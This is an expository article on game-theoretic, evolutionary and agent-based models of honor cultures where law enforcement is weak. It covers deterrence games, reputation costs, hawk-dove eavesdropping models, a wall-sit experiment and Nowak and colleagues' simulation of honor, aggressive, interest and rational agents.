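# Game-theoretic models of honor cultures where law enforcement is weak

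## What is an honor culture, and why does retaliation need explaining?

An honor culture is a society or group in which a person's standing depends on being known to retaliate against attack, theft or insult, even at a loss. The textbook case is a herder, whose wealth is nearly all in animals that thieves can drive off in a single night. *A Critical Examination of Honor Cultures and Herding Societies in Africa* (Moritz 2008) describes the FulBe Mare'en, cattle herders in northern Cameroon whose pastures lie beyond the effective reach of the state. Raids by Musgum fishermen kill the most people there, while heavily armed robbers take the most cattle. Former hired hands and other FulBe also steal. The herders fight the fishermen, run from the robbers if they can, and bring a thieving ex-employee to the police, but they have no police to call on in the pasture during a theft.

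The herder lacks third-party enforcement, in which someone outside the dispute, such as a court, a police force or (in an online market) the platform, punishes wrongdoers or compensates victims. The American South was once in a similar position. In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues describe frontier law enforcement there as inadequate, corrupt or too far away, and cite a North Carolina proverb that every man "should be sheriff on his own hearth."

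A herder who has to enforce the law himself can't guard every animal, so he depends on a reputation for toughness, which is what others believe about how likely he is to fight back, based on his past conduct. Insults matter so much in such places because a man who lets one pass suggests to his neighbors that he might not fight back if they took a cow. Herders aren't the only people who reason this way. Thrasher and Handfield (2018), in *Honor and Violence*, find the same pattern among Montenegrins, Pashtuns and criminal gangs.

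The word "honor" has several meanings. Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2019), in *Cultures of Honor*, separate honor as virtue, which people earn by their conduct, from honor as precedence, which comes with position, wealth or achievement. An honest merchant can have the first and a duke the second without either ever having used violence. The models of honor cultures concern a narrower sense, which the anthropologist Frank Stewart called reflexive honor. Under this code, a man must counterattack when someone impugns his honor, or he loses it. Moritz uses this as his test for what counts as an honor culture. In practice the senses overlap, because where the local code demands retaliation, retaliating is part of what makes a man virtuous.

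Thrasher and Handfield also distinguish revenge violence, which targets outsiders who have wronged the group or one of its members, from what they call purification violence, which targets the group's own members, as when a family kills a daughter for breaking sexual norms. People justify both in the name of honor, but only revenge looks like a way of protecting people and property from outsiders. The models below are about revenge.

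Researchers usually contrast honor cultures with dignity cultures, in which a person's worth is inherent and no insult can take it away. In dignity cultures, the state has taken over vengeance from individuals. Uskul and colleagues acknowledge that both categories are ideal types, and some researchers prefer to rank societies on a scale from weakly to strongly honor-oriented.

Retaliation is puzzling because the person who retaliates risks so much. Writing in the mid-1990s, Cohen and colleagues noted that about half of the American homicides for which police could find a cause seemed to start from an argument or conflict, often over something petty such as a small sum of money or an offensive remark. Linquist, in *Which evolutionary model best explains the culture of honour?*, repeats a claim by Paul Eguchi, an ethnographer of the FulBe, that a third of the prisoners in the Cameroonian city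 of Maroua were there for stabbing to death someone who had insulted their mother. Linquist reports this figure second-hand, so it deserves some caution. Still, a man who kills over an insult recovers no property and may lose his freedom or his life. If people respond at all to the consequences of their actions, retaliation must bring some benefit that outweighs these risks, or must once have done so.

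### The deterrence game

*Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) models the puzzle as a game in which a challenger comes across a defender holding a resource worth *v*, such as food or a tool. The challenger (he) can take the resource or leave it. If he takes it, the defender (she) can yield or fight.

| What happens | Challenger gets | Defender gets |
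|---|---|---|
| He refrains | 0 | *v* |
| He takes, she yields | *v* | 0 |
| He takes, she fights | −*c* | −*c* |

The −*c* is a net figure. Each fighter has an even chance of getting the resource, but the fight does more damage than that chance is worth.

Suppose *v* = 1 and *c* = 3. An even chance of winning something worth 1 is worth 0.5, so for a fight to leave each of them with −3, each must lose 3.5 through injuries and other harm. We can solve the game by working backward from her response. Once he has taken the resource, yielding gives her 0 and fighting gives her −3, so she yields. He can foresee this, so he takes the resource, which gives him 1 instead of the 0 he would get by refraining.

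She might try to prevent this by announcing beforehand that she will fight anyone who touches her property. If he believed her, he would stay away, because 0 is better than −3. But the announcement doesn't change the payoffs. When she has to choose whether to fight, she will still prefer 0 to −3, and he ignores her because he knows this. This is the credibility problem: a threat deters only if the other side expects it to be carried out, and fighting would be against her interest.

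The game does have a peaceful equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither player gains by changing alone. He refrains because she plans to fight, and she loses nothing by planning to fight because she never has to do it. Game theorists usually reject this solution because they require a plan to be the best available at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches when both players follow their plans. This requirement is called subgame perfection, and a plan to fight fails it.

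The defender can deter a challenger without convincing him that she will always fight. Let *q* be the probability he assigns to her fighting. His expected payoff from taking is (1 − *q*)*v* − *qc*, which is positive only when *q* is below *v*/(*v* + *c*). With *v* = 1 and *c* = 3, the threshold is one quarter, so a challenger who puts the chance at 30 percent does better to walk on. More destructive fights lower the threshold, but they also make the threat more painful to carry out.

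### Repetition before witnesses

A herder may face many thieves over his lifetime, and later ones may hear how he treated earlier ones. Fighting a thief today leaves him worse off by 3 than yielding, but each later challenger who hears of the fight and stays away lets him keep a resource worth 1 that he would otherwise have lost. If one fight prevents four such thefts, retaliation that looked pointless in a single encounter leaves him better off overall, at least if he cares about next year roughly as much as this one.

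The witnesses are essential here, because a fight can only deter people who hear about it. Moritz objects to the standard account of herders on this point. A man's reputation is probably common knowledge when the threat to his herd comes from within his own community. But Moritz argues that in most African pastoral societies the threat comes from outsiders, who may have no idea who he is.

There is also a logical difficulty, which Selten (1974) discovered in a commercial version of the game in *The Chain Store Paradox*. A chain store faces potential local competitors one after another, and can either share each market or start a ruinous price war. In theory, it always shares. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains why, using twenty markets. In the last market, the chain has no future business to protect, so it shares. Everyone knows this, so a fight in the nineteenth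 market can't influence what happens in the twentieth, and the chain shares the nineteenth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier market. Common sense suggests fighting the early entrants to scare off the rest, and Selten found the gap between the theoretical result and plausible behavior disturbing.

So repetition with a known end isn't enough to explain retaliation among perfectly informed, perfectly rational players. It can be enough if challengers don't know what kind of defender they face, because fighting back leaves them unsure, while a single surrender shows that the defender is weak. Thrasher and Handfield interpret honor here as just the status of not yet having been proven weak.

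The economist Robert Frank proposed a different solution, which Linquist discusses: a person who can't restrain his anger is committed to revenge whether or not it is worthwhile. If other people can see his temper, for instance in how he reacts to a slight, they will believe the threat and seldom test it. A temper that looks irrational in the moment could therefore leave him better off over a lifetime. This would also explain why people who retaliate rarely feel that they are following a strategy.

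### Evolutionary models

Evolutionary models start with a population in which each individual follows a strategy, a rule for what to do in each situation of the game. Individuals don't have to calculate their best response, which hardly anyone does after having a cow stolen. They meet, play and collect payoffs. Strategies that do well become more common, either because successful individuals leave more offspring, who inherit the strategy, or because other people imitate them. The modeler then looks at which strategies remain after a long time.

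Genetic inheritance and imitation can favor the same behavior, but when it appears and how long it lasts may differ. Linquist points out that if harsh conditions trigger a genetic disposition to violent self-defense, the behavior should appear fairly soon after a population takes up herding. Norms that parents teach their children can persist after the conditions that favored them are gone.

The main test in these models is whether a strategy or population state is evolutionarily stable, which means that a few individuals behaving differently cannot displace it. Suppose every challenger takes and every defender yields, with the same payoffs as before and no reputations. A lone defender who fights gets −3 while her neighbors get 0, and a lone challenger who refrains gets 0 while his neighbors get 1. Because both do worse than their neighbors, neither behavior spreads, and this kind of anarchy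 is stable.

In a population where challengers always refrain and defenders would always fight, a defender who would yield if challenged does just as well as the others, because nobody ever tests her. Berger and De Silva note that nothing keeps the number of such defenders down, so it can drift upward by chance. With *v* = 1 and *c* = 3, once more than three quarters of defenders would yield, challengers do better by taking than by refraining, and the peace breaks down. So the threat to fight is again empty, though it takes longer to fail. For retaliation to survive, a model has to add something to the basic game, and the obvious candidate is letting players observe past conduct.

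Mathematical proofs about such populations tend to need unrealistic assumptions. Berger and De Silva's proofs assume an infinite population whose members know exactly what everyone else is doing and never make a mistake. So they also built an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many individuals follow simple rules and the researcher observes what happens to the population as a whole. Their model had 10,000 agents, who occasionally played the wrong move, misread someone's reputation or tried a strategy at random. When an agent had a chance to change strategy, it looked at its 100 friends and copied the strategy that had earned its users the most on average, without calculating a best response.

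Simulations like this can include error, gossip and patchy social networks, which are too complex to work out by hand. However, a simulation only covers the rules and numbers that somebody chose to run. A result that holds across many settings is much more informative than one that depends on a particular combination. Even so, it only shows what could happen in a population of that sort, and doesn't establish whether it happened among actual herders.

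### The central hypothesis

Most of this work centers on the hypothesis that reputations for retaliation spread where goods are easily stolen and enforcement is weak, and recede when enforcement becomes reliable. Shackelford (2005) argues in *An Evolutionary Psychological Perspective on Cultures of Honor* that these cultures start where other men can steal a man's resources in full and the governing body is weak. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's well-known claim that herding produces honor cultures is an application of this hypothesis. In simulations for *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, honor strategies survived when authorities were ineffective, even in very harsh environments, and died out when institutions were reliable.

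The deterrence game gives a rough idea of why enforcement should matter. Suppose a court can leave a thief at −3, as a fight would, but the victim loses nothing by using it. By the same arithmetic as before, the court makes theft unprofitable if it succeeds slightly more than one time in four, even when everyone knows the defender is meek. A tough defender then gains nothing from her toughness and still loses 3 in every fight she picks. The calculation leaves out a lot, such as whether the victim trusts the court enough to use it and whether her neighbors despise her for doing so.

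The hypothesis also doesn't imply that every place with weak courts will develop an honor culture, because revenge is only one way to enforce cooperation without a central authority. Otto compares it with two others in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*. Quechua farming communities in the Andes relied on reciprocal obligation, so a cheat risked losing a valuable partner. Chinese clans collectively shut wrongdoers out of future dealings. Pashtun tribes, by contrast, have a code that demands violent revenge. In Otto's model, revenge is more likely to prevail where people depend less on reciprocal relationships, give more weight to the future and already believe that a wronged person must respond to regain moral standing. That last condition is a problem for explaining how honor cultures begin, because it assumes that part of the culture already exists.

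## When does a reputation for retaliation repay its cost?

Fighting a thief can deter later thefts. Whether that makes the fight worthwhile depends on how many more challengers the defender will face, how many of them will hear about the fight, and how much she would lose by yielding. A herder who can usually get his cow back through a court has less reason to risk his life for it.

### A break-even condition

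A short calculation combines these considerations. It is our own illustration, not a published result. Suppose a defender meets one challenger in every period. If people know her as weak, every challenger takes from her. Once they have seen her fight, they all leave her alone. As in the deterrence game, the resource is worth *v* and a fight leaves her with −*c*. The calculation also needs three probabilities:

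- *δ* is the chance, at the end of each period, that the relationship continues into another one.
- *o* is the chance that other people see a given fight.
- *q* is the effectiveness of authorities, meaning the probability that an authority intervenes successfully when a victim calls on it. Success here means that a defender who yielded gets her loss back. (Earlier, *q* stood for the challenger's estimate of her chance of fighting.)

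Yielding today gives her *qv* on average, and fighting gives her −*c*. Fighting therefore leaves her worse off today by *c* + *qv*, the damage from the fight plus the compensation she could have expected from yielding.

In each later period, a defender known as weak can expect *qv*, while one known as tough keeps the whole *v*. A tough reputation is therefore worth (1 − *q*)*v* per period. The expected number of later periods is *δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …, which adds up to *δ*/(1 − *δ*). She gains the reputation only if somebody sees the fight, so fighting pays when

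*oδ*(1 − *q*)*v*/(1 − *δ*) > *c* + *qv*

With *v* = 1 and *c* = 3 as before, *δ* = 0.9 (so that she can expect nine more periods) and *o* = 0.5, the left side is 4.5(1 − *q*) and the right side is 3 + *q*. Without any authority, a fight loses her 3 and gains her 4.5 on average, so it is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when *q* reaches 1.5/5.5, or about 27 percent. An authority can therefore fail almost three times in four and still make retaliation a net loss. It lowers the left side because being known as weak does her less harm, and it raises the right side because she may lose compensation by fighting.

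If nobody sees her first fight, she can fight the next thief. The chance to try again doesn't change the break-even point, because she faces the same choice as before.

Reputations may also fade, as people forget or new challengers move in. Suppose her reputation lapses with probability *f* in each period, so that she counts as weak again. The denominator on the left then becomes 1 − *δ*(1 − *f*), which makes the benefit smaller. With the numbers above, fighting is never worthwhile once *f* is higher than about 5.6 percent, even where there is no authority. A reputation therefore has to last about 18 periods on average to be worth one fight. She could fight again to renew it, but a second fight won't be worthwhile if the first wasn't.

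| Change from the example | Fighting pays while *q* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Other people see every fight (*o* = 1) | 60% |
| Other people see one fight in four (*o* = 0.25) | never pays |
| Fights do half the damage (*c* = 1.5) | 55% |
| Relationships last longer (*δ* = 0.95) | 62% |
| Relationships are shorter (*δ* = 0.8) | never pays |
| Reputations lapse 2% of the time (*f* = 0.02) | 17% |
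| Reputations lapse 10% of the time (*f* = 0.1) | never pays |

The threshold varies too much for 27 percent to serve as an estimate for any real society, but the direction of each change is more reliable. Retaliation is more worthwhile in a small, settled community where news travels than among strangers who will soon move on.

This result assumes that the authority returns property but doesn't punish the thief, so he has nothing to lose by trying. If it also punished him, like the court in the earlier example, toughness would add no protection once *q* passed 25 percent. The result also assumes that the authority doesn't punish the defender for fighting. A prison sentence for stabbing a thief would add to *c*.

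The strongest assumption is that one visible fight ends all further challenges. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?* reports two experiments on whether aggression deters opponents or provokes them. The results fitted the deterrence view when the cost of building up the capacity to hurt others was low or high, but not when it was in between. So a defender who fights may sometimes start an arms race.

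### Why would a challenger bother to find out?

The calculation also assumes that challengers know whom they are dealing with. Berger and De Silva point out that earlier evolutionary models made much the same assumption. In those models, challengers got this information for free, and each defender either always fought or never did. A challenger who knew one of a defender's past actions therefore knew what she would do next, which largely removed the credibility problem.

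In Berger and De Silva's model, challengers instead incur a cost *a* to learn whether a defender has a reputation for being tough or weak. The cost may be small, since in a community of moderate size it can mean just listening to gossip. But a challenger will only incur it if the information is likely to change what he does. He has three strategies worth considering: always take, always respect the defender's property, or check her reputation and take only if she is weak. (He could also check and ignore the result, or take only from tough defenders, but these strategies do badly whatever the defenders do.) If defenders either always fight or always yield, his payoffs are as follows.

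| Challenger's strategy | Meets a fighter | Meets a yielder |
|---|---|---|
| Always take | −*c* | *v* |
| Always respect | 0 | 0 |
| Check first | −*a* | *v* − *a* |

With *v* = 1, *c* = 3 and *a* = 0.1, a potential robber does better by checking than by always taking if more than about 3 percent of defenders are fighters, because he avoids fights. Checking also beats always respecting if more than 10 percent are yielders, because he can find people to rob. Checking is therefore his best strategy when fighters make up between about 3 and 90 percent of defenders. Outside that range, defenders are so alike that checking isn't worthwhile.

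Defenders face a similar tradeoff. Fighters and yielders do equally well against challengers who always respect. Against a challenger who checks, a fighter keeps her resource and a yielder loses it. Against one who always takes, a fighter gets −3 and a yielder gets 0. So fighting does better than yielding only if challengers who check outnumber those who always take by more than three to one.

Therefore, the only evolutionarily stable state is the one in which all challengers take and all defenders yield. A lone fighter in that population gains nothing from her reputation, because nobody checks it. Suppose instead that every challenger checks and every defender would fight. Since all the defenders are alike, checking gains the challengers nothing, and those who respect everyone without checking do better by *a*. The population then consists of challengers who always respect and defenders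 who would always fight, and, as before, nothing stops yielders from accumulating. So if information has any price, however small, no peaceful state is evolutionarily stable.

### How deterrence can take hold anyway

Deterrence may still last even if it fails this test. Berger and De Silva also model how a population changes over time when individuals occasionally switch to whatever strategy is best against the current mix. The outcome depends on how much challengers learn when they check.

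Suppose first that challengers who check a defender's reputation learn only what she did the last time someone took from her. She counts as tough if she fought and weak if she yielded. Her reputation doesn't change when a challenger leaves her alone. A tough reputation therefore tends to last, since challengers who check it won't take from her, and she won't have to fight again until she meets one who takes without checking. A weak reputation can change sooner, because challengers keep taking from her and each time she has another chance to fight.

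When a population has a fair mix of fighters and yielders, challengers start to check which kind of defender they face, because the difference matters. Once enough challengers check, fighters do better than yielders and multiply. When nearly all defenders are fighters, checking is no longer worthwhile, so challengers stop checking and respect everyone's property. Berger and De Silva compare the challengers who check to a catalyst, because they bring about deterrence and then disappear.

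The arithmetic above also suggests why the peace can survive as yielders slowly accumulate. With *a* = 0.1, checking becomes worthwhile again once yielders exceed 10 percent of defenders, well before they reach the 75 percent at which taking without checking would be worthwhile. Challengers who check then rob the yielders and leave the fighters alone, so fighters become more common again. The set of peaceful mixtures is stable as a whole, although no single mixture of fighters and yielders is. A population that small disturbances push out of the set tends to return to it.

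The starting point still matters, because a population in which almost everyone takes and yields stays that way. Berger and De Silva show that the range of such starting points is small when checking lowers payoffs much less than fighting does, and they suggest that this may be why human groups seldom end up in such anarchy. This is reasonable, but a small range in the model is reassuring only if real groups are equally likely to start anywhere, and a group in which nobody has ever defended anything starts inside that range.

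### Why a longer record makes things worse

One might expect deterrence to work better if challengers could see more of a defender's past. In this model, it collapses.

The reason is that defenders can mix, fighting on some occasions and yielding on others. Let *Q* be the probability with which a given defender fights. As in the basic deterrence game, a challenger who knows *Q* is indifferent between taking and respecting when it equals

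*Q*\* = *v*/(*v* + *c*)

which is 25 percent with *v* = 1 and *c* = 3. When challengers see only the last action, mixing never pays. A defender does better by either always fighting or always yielding, so those who mix die out, and the population keeps the contrast between fighters and yielders that makes checking worthwhile.

A challenger who can see a long record can estimate *Q* quite accurately. His best rule is to respect defenders who fight more often than *Q*\* and take from the rest. This gives a defender no reason to fight much more often than *Q*\*. Fighting just over a quarter of the time earns her the same respect as fighting every time, and she loses less when she meets a challenger who takes without checking her record. Defenders therefore all end up fighting at rates close to *Q*\*. Checking records is then a waste of money, so challengers stop. Without checks, defenders get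 no reward for fighting even a quarter of the time, so yielders come back, followed by challengers who always take, until every challenger takes and every defender yields.

Each challenger prefers seeing the full record to seeing only part of it, but when all challengers see the full record, defenders lose their protection. Berger and De Silva describe this as a social dilemma.

Their simulations produced broadly similar results. In one run with *v* = 1, *c* = 1.5 and *a* = 0.1, where challengers saw only the last action, about 70 percent of challengers came to respect everyone, about 20 percent kept checking, and a little taking and fighting remained. In another run with the same payoffs, where challengers saw the last 35 actions, deterrence broke down in the order just described. Between these two record lengths, defenders' average payoffs fell slowly as the record got longer, then dropped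 suddenly at a critical length.

This is consistent with the break-even condition, where more observation always helps the defender, because *o* is the chance that people hear about a fight at all, while the length of the record is how many of her past actions they can compare. A community can spread news of a recent fight widely while keeping little record of what people did before. This combination suits deterrence best, and most village gossip presumably works this way.

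In the break-even condition, a higher cost of fighting, *c*, only makes retaliation harder to justify. In the simulations, deterrence failed when *c* was low and succeeded when it was high, because challengers could respond. Always taking beats checking only while the share of fighters is below *a*/*c*, so the more damage a fight does, the fewer fighters it takes to make challengers careful. With *a* = 0.1, that threshold is 20 percent when *c* = 0.5 and about 3 percent when *c* = 3. Dangerous weapons therefore make each act of retaliation harder to justify, but they may also make retaliation necessary less often.

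### When bystanders watch who wins

When deterrence succeeds in Berger and De Silva's model, there is very little violence. The model therefore fits a quiet village where people keep dogs and shotguns better than it fits a place where men kill each other over insults. Models from the study of animal behavior allow for more fighting.

These models start from the hawk–dove game, in which two individuals want a resource worth *V* that neither owns. Each can play hawk, which means escalating, or dove, which means backing off if the other escalates. A hawk takes the resource from a dove without a fight, and two doves each have an even chance of getting it. Two hawks fight, again with even chances, and the loser suffers an injury whose harm, *C*, is greater than *V*. Hawks do better than doves when hawks are rare and worse when they are common, so the population settles where the share of hawks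 is *V*/*C*.

In 2001, the Cambridge biologist Rufus Johnstone added eavesdroppers to this game. An eavesdropper plays dove against anyone who won their last encounter and hawk against anyone who lost it. Johnstone found that eavesdropping increases violence, because winning a fight also makes the next opponent more likely to back off. He wrote that this "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource," which makes more individuals willing to fight for it. Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* reports that many researchers had expected less violence, since eavesdropping lets individuals avoid dangerous opponents.

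*Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) restates and extends Johnstone's model. Its equilibrium formulas imply that the share of unconditional hawks stays at *V*/*C*, so eavesdroppers replace only doves. This increases fighting because doves never escalate, while eavesdroppers escalate half the time, since every encounter has one winner and one loser. If *V* is three quarters of *C*, the population settles at 75 percent hawks, 21 percent eavesdroppers and 4 percent doves. About 72 percent of encounters then turn into fights, compared with 56 percent when nobody eavesdrops. Eavesdroppers avoid some fights, as expected, but this lowers the figure only from about 73 percent, the rate if equally aggressive individuals met at random.

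Baker and colleagues studied the effect of kinship and found some exceptions to Johnstone's result. When individuals mostly meet close relatives, doves take over and fighting stops. Eavesdropping can also reduce conflict, but only in a narrow range of cases where individuals are moderately related, fights do little harm and eavesdroppers often get the facts wrong. Johnstone's result still holds among unrelated individuals.

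Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2007), in *Social Eavesdropping*, changed a different assumption and reversed the result. Chance decides who wins a fight in Johnstone's model, whereas in theirs individuals differ in strength and the stronger one always wins. Each knows its own strength but not its opponent's, and fights only if its strength is above some threshold. The model groups individuals in threes, so that one can watch the other two fight.

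In this model, a victory is evidence of strength, so an individual that has seen its opponent win does better to back off unless it is very strong itself. The strength threshold for fighting a known winner is always higher than the ordinary threshold, so watching reduces aggression. If a fight harms each side by as much as the prize is worth, however well or badly matched they are, a third of individuals are strong enough to fight when nobody has watched anyone, but only one in fifteen is strong enough to fight a known winner. If everyone is equally strong, watching has no effect on the thresholds, because there is nothing to learn.

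Fish behave in roughly this way. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt cite experiments in which male Siamese fighting fish were more willing to fight a neighbor they had watched lose than one they had watched win. Green swordtails that had watched a fight were less likely to start one with the winner. These results confirm that bystanders use what they see, but they don't settle whether eavesdropping increases or reduces fighting overall, since eavesdroppers in Johnstone's model also avoid winners.

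According to Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, McElreath also concluded, in *Reputation and the evolution of conflict* (2003), that reputation would tend to reduce fighting at equilibrium in his model.

### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement depends on whether someone can gain a good reputation by picking a fight. In Johnstone's model anyone can try, because each fighter has an even chance of winning and any winner, however lucky, earns the next opponent's deference. If the stronger side always wins, a weak individual who picks fights becomes known as a loser. Real fights are somewhere in between. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt conjecture that observers would discourage aggression less if strength predicted the winner less reliably.

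In Berger and De Silva's model, a defender earns a reputation by fighting, whether or not she wins, which is closest to how honor usually works. But she can fight only after somebody takes from her, and challengers gain no reputation from taking. As deterrence succeeds, defenders have fewer occasions to fight. An honor culture in which young men can also gain standing by provoking each other would be more like Johnstone's model, and we should expect it to be more violent.

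In experiments reported in *The value of vengefulness*, Benard (2015) compared reputations for hitting back with reputations for hitting first. People became more aggressive when they could earn a reputation for hitting back, but not when they could earn one for starting fights. Reputations for hitting back also deterred others more effectively, and people saw them as better evidence of underlying competitive ability. So observers seem to treat retaliation as a sign of both strength and temper, which the models separate.

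Szekely and Gambetta (2020), in *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?*, note that the subjects in Benard's experiments believed they were playing against people, but their partners were simulated and had fixed strategies. The experiments therefore show how an individual responds to the chance to gain a reputation, but not how much fighting is left once everyone has responded to everyone else.

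The models also measure peace differently. If everyone steals and no one resists, there are thefts but no fights. Successful deterrence brings slightly more fighting than this, but far less theft. The hawk–dove models have no owners and therefore no theft, so they measure only how often two individuals fight. Information could easily reduce fighting while increasing theft, or the reverse.

Szekely and Gambetta found something similar in an experiment designed to resemble a prison. They recruited 198 men, mostly students in Bologna. Each played both a "veteran" with 3 units of money and a "rookie" with 10. The veteran could leave the rookie alone or challenge him. If the rookie yielded, they swapped amounts. If he resisted, they competed to see who could stay longer in a wall sit, a painful position with the back against a wall and the knees bent. The winner got 6 and the loser nothing. Before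 playing, everyone did wall sits that were graded for toughness. In some sessions, veterans saw the rookie's grade from a wall sit he had done knowing they would see the grade. In others, they also saw a less reliable grade from an earlier wall sit. In the rest, they saw no grades.

| Outcome when pairing players at random | No information | One grade | Two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran leaves rookie alone | 21% | 21% | 25% |
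| Rookie yields | 29% | 42% | 41% |
| Fight | 50% | 37% | 34% |

Fights became less common when veterans had information, as Szekely and Gambetta had predicted, but their theory implied that fights would nearly disappear. They also describe an earlier experiment by Przepiorka and colleagues, in which credible reputations for fighting ability eventually reduced conflict among people who met repeatedly and formed a hierarchy.

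But the rookies were hardly any safer from being challenged. Only 12 percent of players earned the top grade in the wall sit that veterans could see, and veterans kept challenging most of the others. The main change was that more of the challenges ended with the rookie handing over his money.

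## Which strategies spread when authorities are unreliable?

The models above give a person under attack two choices, fighting and yielding. Most people have a third, which is to call for help, and whether that is wise depends on how likely help is to come. *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, which Andrzej Nowak, Michele Gelfand and three colleagues published in 2016, builds this choice into an agent-based model. Each agent follows one of four strategies for life:

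- Aggressive agents attack others who seem weaker than they are.
- Honor agents fight back whenever someone challenges them, even against a stronger opponent.
- Interest agents call the police.
- Rational agents fight back if they think they are stronger than the challenger, and otherwise surrender.

The strategies' names are only labels, and the "rational" agents often don't do best. Each strategy begins with a quarter of the population. Aggressive agents start most confrontations, though honor agents occasionally start one too.

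### Strength, reputation and death

Every agent has a strength and a reputation. Strength affects who wins fights and who survives, but other agents see only reputation, which starts equal to strength and then changes with the agent's conduct. Agents use reputations to choose victims and to decide whether to resist, so an agent whose reputation exceeds its strength is safer than its strength alone would make it.

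The agents live on a grid of 100 rows by 100 columns. Each is linked to the 48 neighbors within three rows and three columns and, on average, to one more random agent who may be far away. Real social networks look roughly like this, since most people know their neighbors and a few people elsewhere. The program repeatedly picks an agent at random and then one of its contacts. If the agent challenges the contact, the consequences depend on how the contact responds.

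| Target's response | Effect on challenger | Effect on target |
|---|---|---|
| Fights and wins | Large loss of strength; loses reputation | Medium loss of strength; large gain in reputation |
| Fights and loses | Medium loss of strength; small gain in reputation | Large loss of strength; moderate gain in reputation |
| Surrenders | Keeps its strength; gains more reputation than by winning a fight | Small loss of strength; loses reputation |
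| Calls the police, who come | Largest loss of strength; loses as much reputation as by losing a fight | Keeps its strength; loses more reputation than by surrendering |
| Calls the police, who don't come | Keeps its strength; largest gain in reputation | Large loss of strength; large loss of reputation |

No outcome in this table increases an agent's strength. An attacker whose victim surrenders gains reputation but no property, so the model fits bullying better than theft. Agents regain strength only by resting, at 0.5 percent per step.

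An agent dies when its strength falls below a survival threshold, which Nowak and colleagues call the toughness of the environment. Agents also die at random from old age. A new agent replaces each one that dies and usually takes the strategy of one of the dead agent's contacts. Very rarely, it takes a strategy from the starting mix, so no strategy can disappear for good. Strength alone doesn't give an agent more offspring, so a strategy spreads by keeping its users alive while their neighbors die. Aggression can do this because it weakens the neighbors.

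### What survived

Nowak and colleagues varied the effectiveness of authorities from 0 to 100 percent and the survival threshold from 5 to 60 percent of maximum strength. They ran the simulation ten times for each of 5,500 combinations. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, with about one chance to interact per agent per step. They averaged the results over the last 30,000 steps, when the starting conditions no longer mattered. Based on child mortality, they consider a threshold of about 40 percent roughly equivalent to conditions in the toughest places in modern times.

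Honor agents survived harsh conditions but became scarce once authorities succeeded more than about half the time, even in mild environments. Aggressive agents survived under much the same conditions as honor agents, and interest and rational agents replaced both where authorities were reliable. The article describes the toughness of the environment as crucial too, but these results seem to depend more on the authorities. The 50 percent figure is higher than the 27 percent break-even level in the earlier example, but the payoffs differ.

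Two further sets of runs help explain the result. In one, which had no honor agents, aggressive agents took over completely where authorities were weak. Where authorities were stronger, aggressive agents still died out, leaving interest and rational agents as before. So honor agents held back aggression only where authorities were too weak to do it.

In the other set, honor agents kept their original reputations whatever they did. As we would expect from the deterrence game, they nearly vanished, and aggressive agents took over where authorities were weak.

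### One turn of the cycle

The shares of aggressive and honor agents rise and fall in turn, although the averages might suggest stable proportions. Nowak and colleagues describe in detail one run in which authorities were 5 percent effective and the survival threshold was 25 percent.

When most agents are rational, aggressive agents attack those who look weaker, and the victims surrender. Each surrender takes a little strength from the victim and none from the attacker, whose reputation also rises. The victims gradually weaken and die, and aggressive agents replace many of them. In one simulation run, a cluster of aggressive agents formed on the grid and grew, two more clusters appeared, and aggressive agents eventually dominated.

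Small groups of honor agents then formed at the edges of the aggressive clusters. Attacking an honor agent always costs the attacker strength, even if the attacker wins, and it improves the honor agent's reputation whoever wins. Honor agents who survive their first few fights therefore face fewer attacks and have time to recover, and on average they become stronger than other agents. Honor agents spread into the aggressive clusters and almost eliminated them.

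This success made the honor strategy less useful. Rational agents spread and replaced most of the honor agents, while interest agents became somewhat more common. The likely reason is that an honor agent still fights every challenger, even those who will probably beat it, and sometimes starts fights itself. A rational agent avoids the worst of these losses by surrendering, which is an advantage as long as few attackers are around to exploit it. Once honor agents were rare, a new aggressive cluster appeared in the lower left, and the cycle began again.

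Nowak and colleagues compare the rise and fall of aggressive and honor agents to the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. Foxes multiply when there are plenty of rabbits, eat most of them and then starve, which allows the rabbits to recover. In the simulation, honor agents increase after aggressive agents, as foxes do after rabbits. But this comparison leaves out the rational agents, without whom the aggressive agents would have nobody to exploit. Rock, paper, scissors is a closer match, because aggressive agents displace rational ones, honor agents displace aggressive ones, and rational agents displace honor agents.

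In Berger and De Silva's model, yielders increase only by chance in peaceful times. Here, rational agents have a real advantage over honor agents during peace, and honor becomes worthwhile again only after aggression returns.

The cycle is hard to test against history because the model's steps have no defined length in real time. The 30,000 steps that Nowak and colleagues analyzed usually contained at least seven cycles, so a cycle typically took up to about 4,300 steps, but a step could be a day or a year.

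### How much depends on the rules?

Nowak and colleagues repeated the simulation, varying the parameter values, the amount of aggression, the rate of recovery and the network of contacts. They report that the results held, except that honor agents survived only when reputations could change. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the particular numbers they chose. But most of these checks keep the same basic rules, some of which help honor agents considerably.

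The most important assumption in Nowak and colleagues' model is probably that losing a fight bravely improves a target's reputation. An honor agent's reputation rises every time someone attacks it, so even a weak one can become intimidating if it lives long enough. In Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt's model, by contrast, an individual that loses a fight reveals that it is weak. If onlookers in Nowak and colleagues' model reacted the same way, weak honor agents would presumably attract more attacks and die sooner. The runs with fixed reputations confirm that honor agents need some reward for fighting, but not whether they need one for losing.

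This rule also makes the explanation partly circular, because onlookers who admire a man for standing up to a stronger opponent already share some of the values of an honor culture. The simulation explains how such a culture could spread among people who judge each other that way, but not why they began to. Otto's model of revenge has a similar gap.

Agents who call the police lose more reputation than those who surrender, which makes them attractive victims. This speeds up the decline of interest agents where the police seldom come, but probably hurts aggressive agents where the police usually come, because they keep attacking the people whose calls do them the most damage. A real thief would learn to avoid a shopkeeper whose calls always brought a patrol car, but reputation in the model reflects only willingness and ability to fight, not how well the law protects someone.

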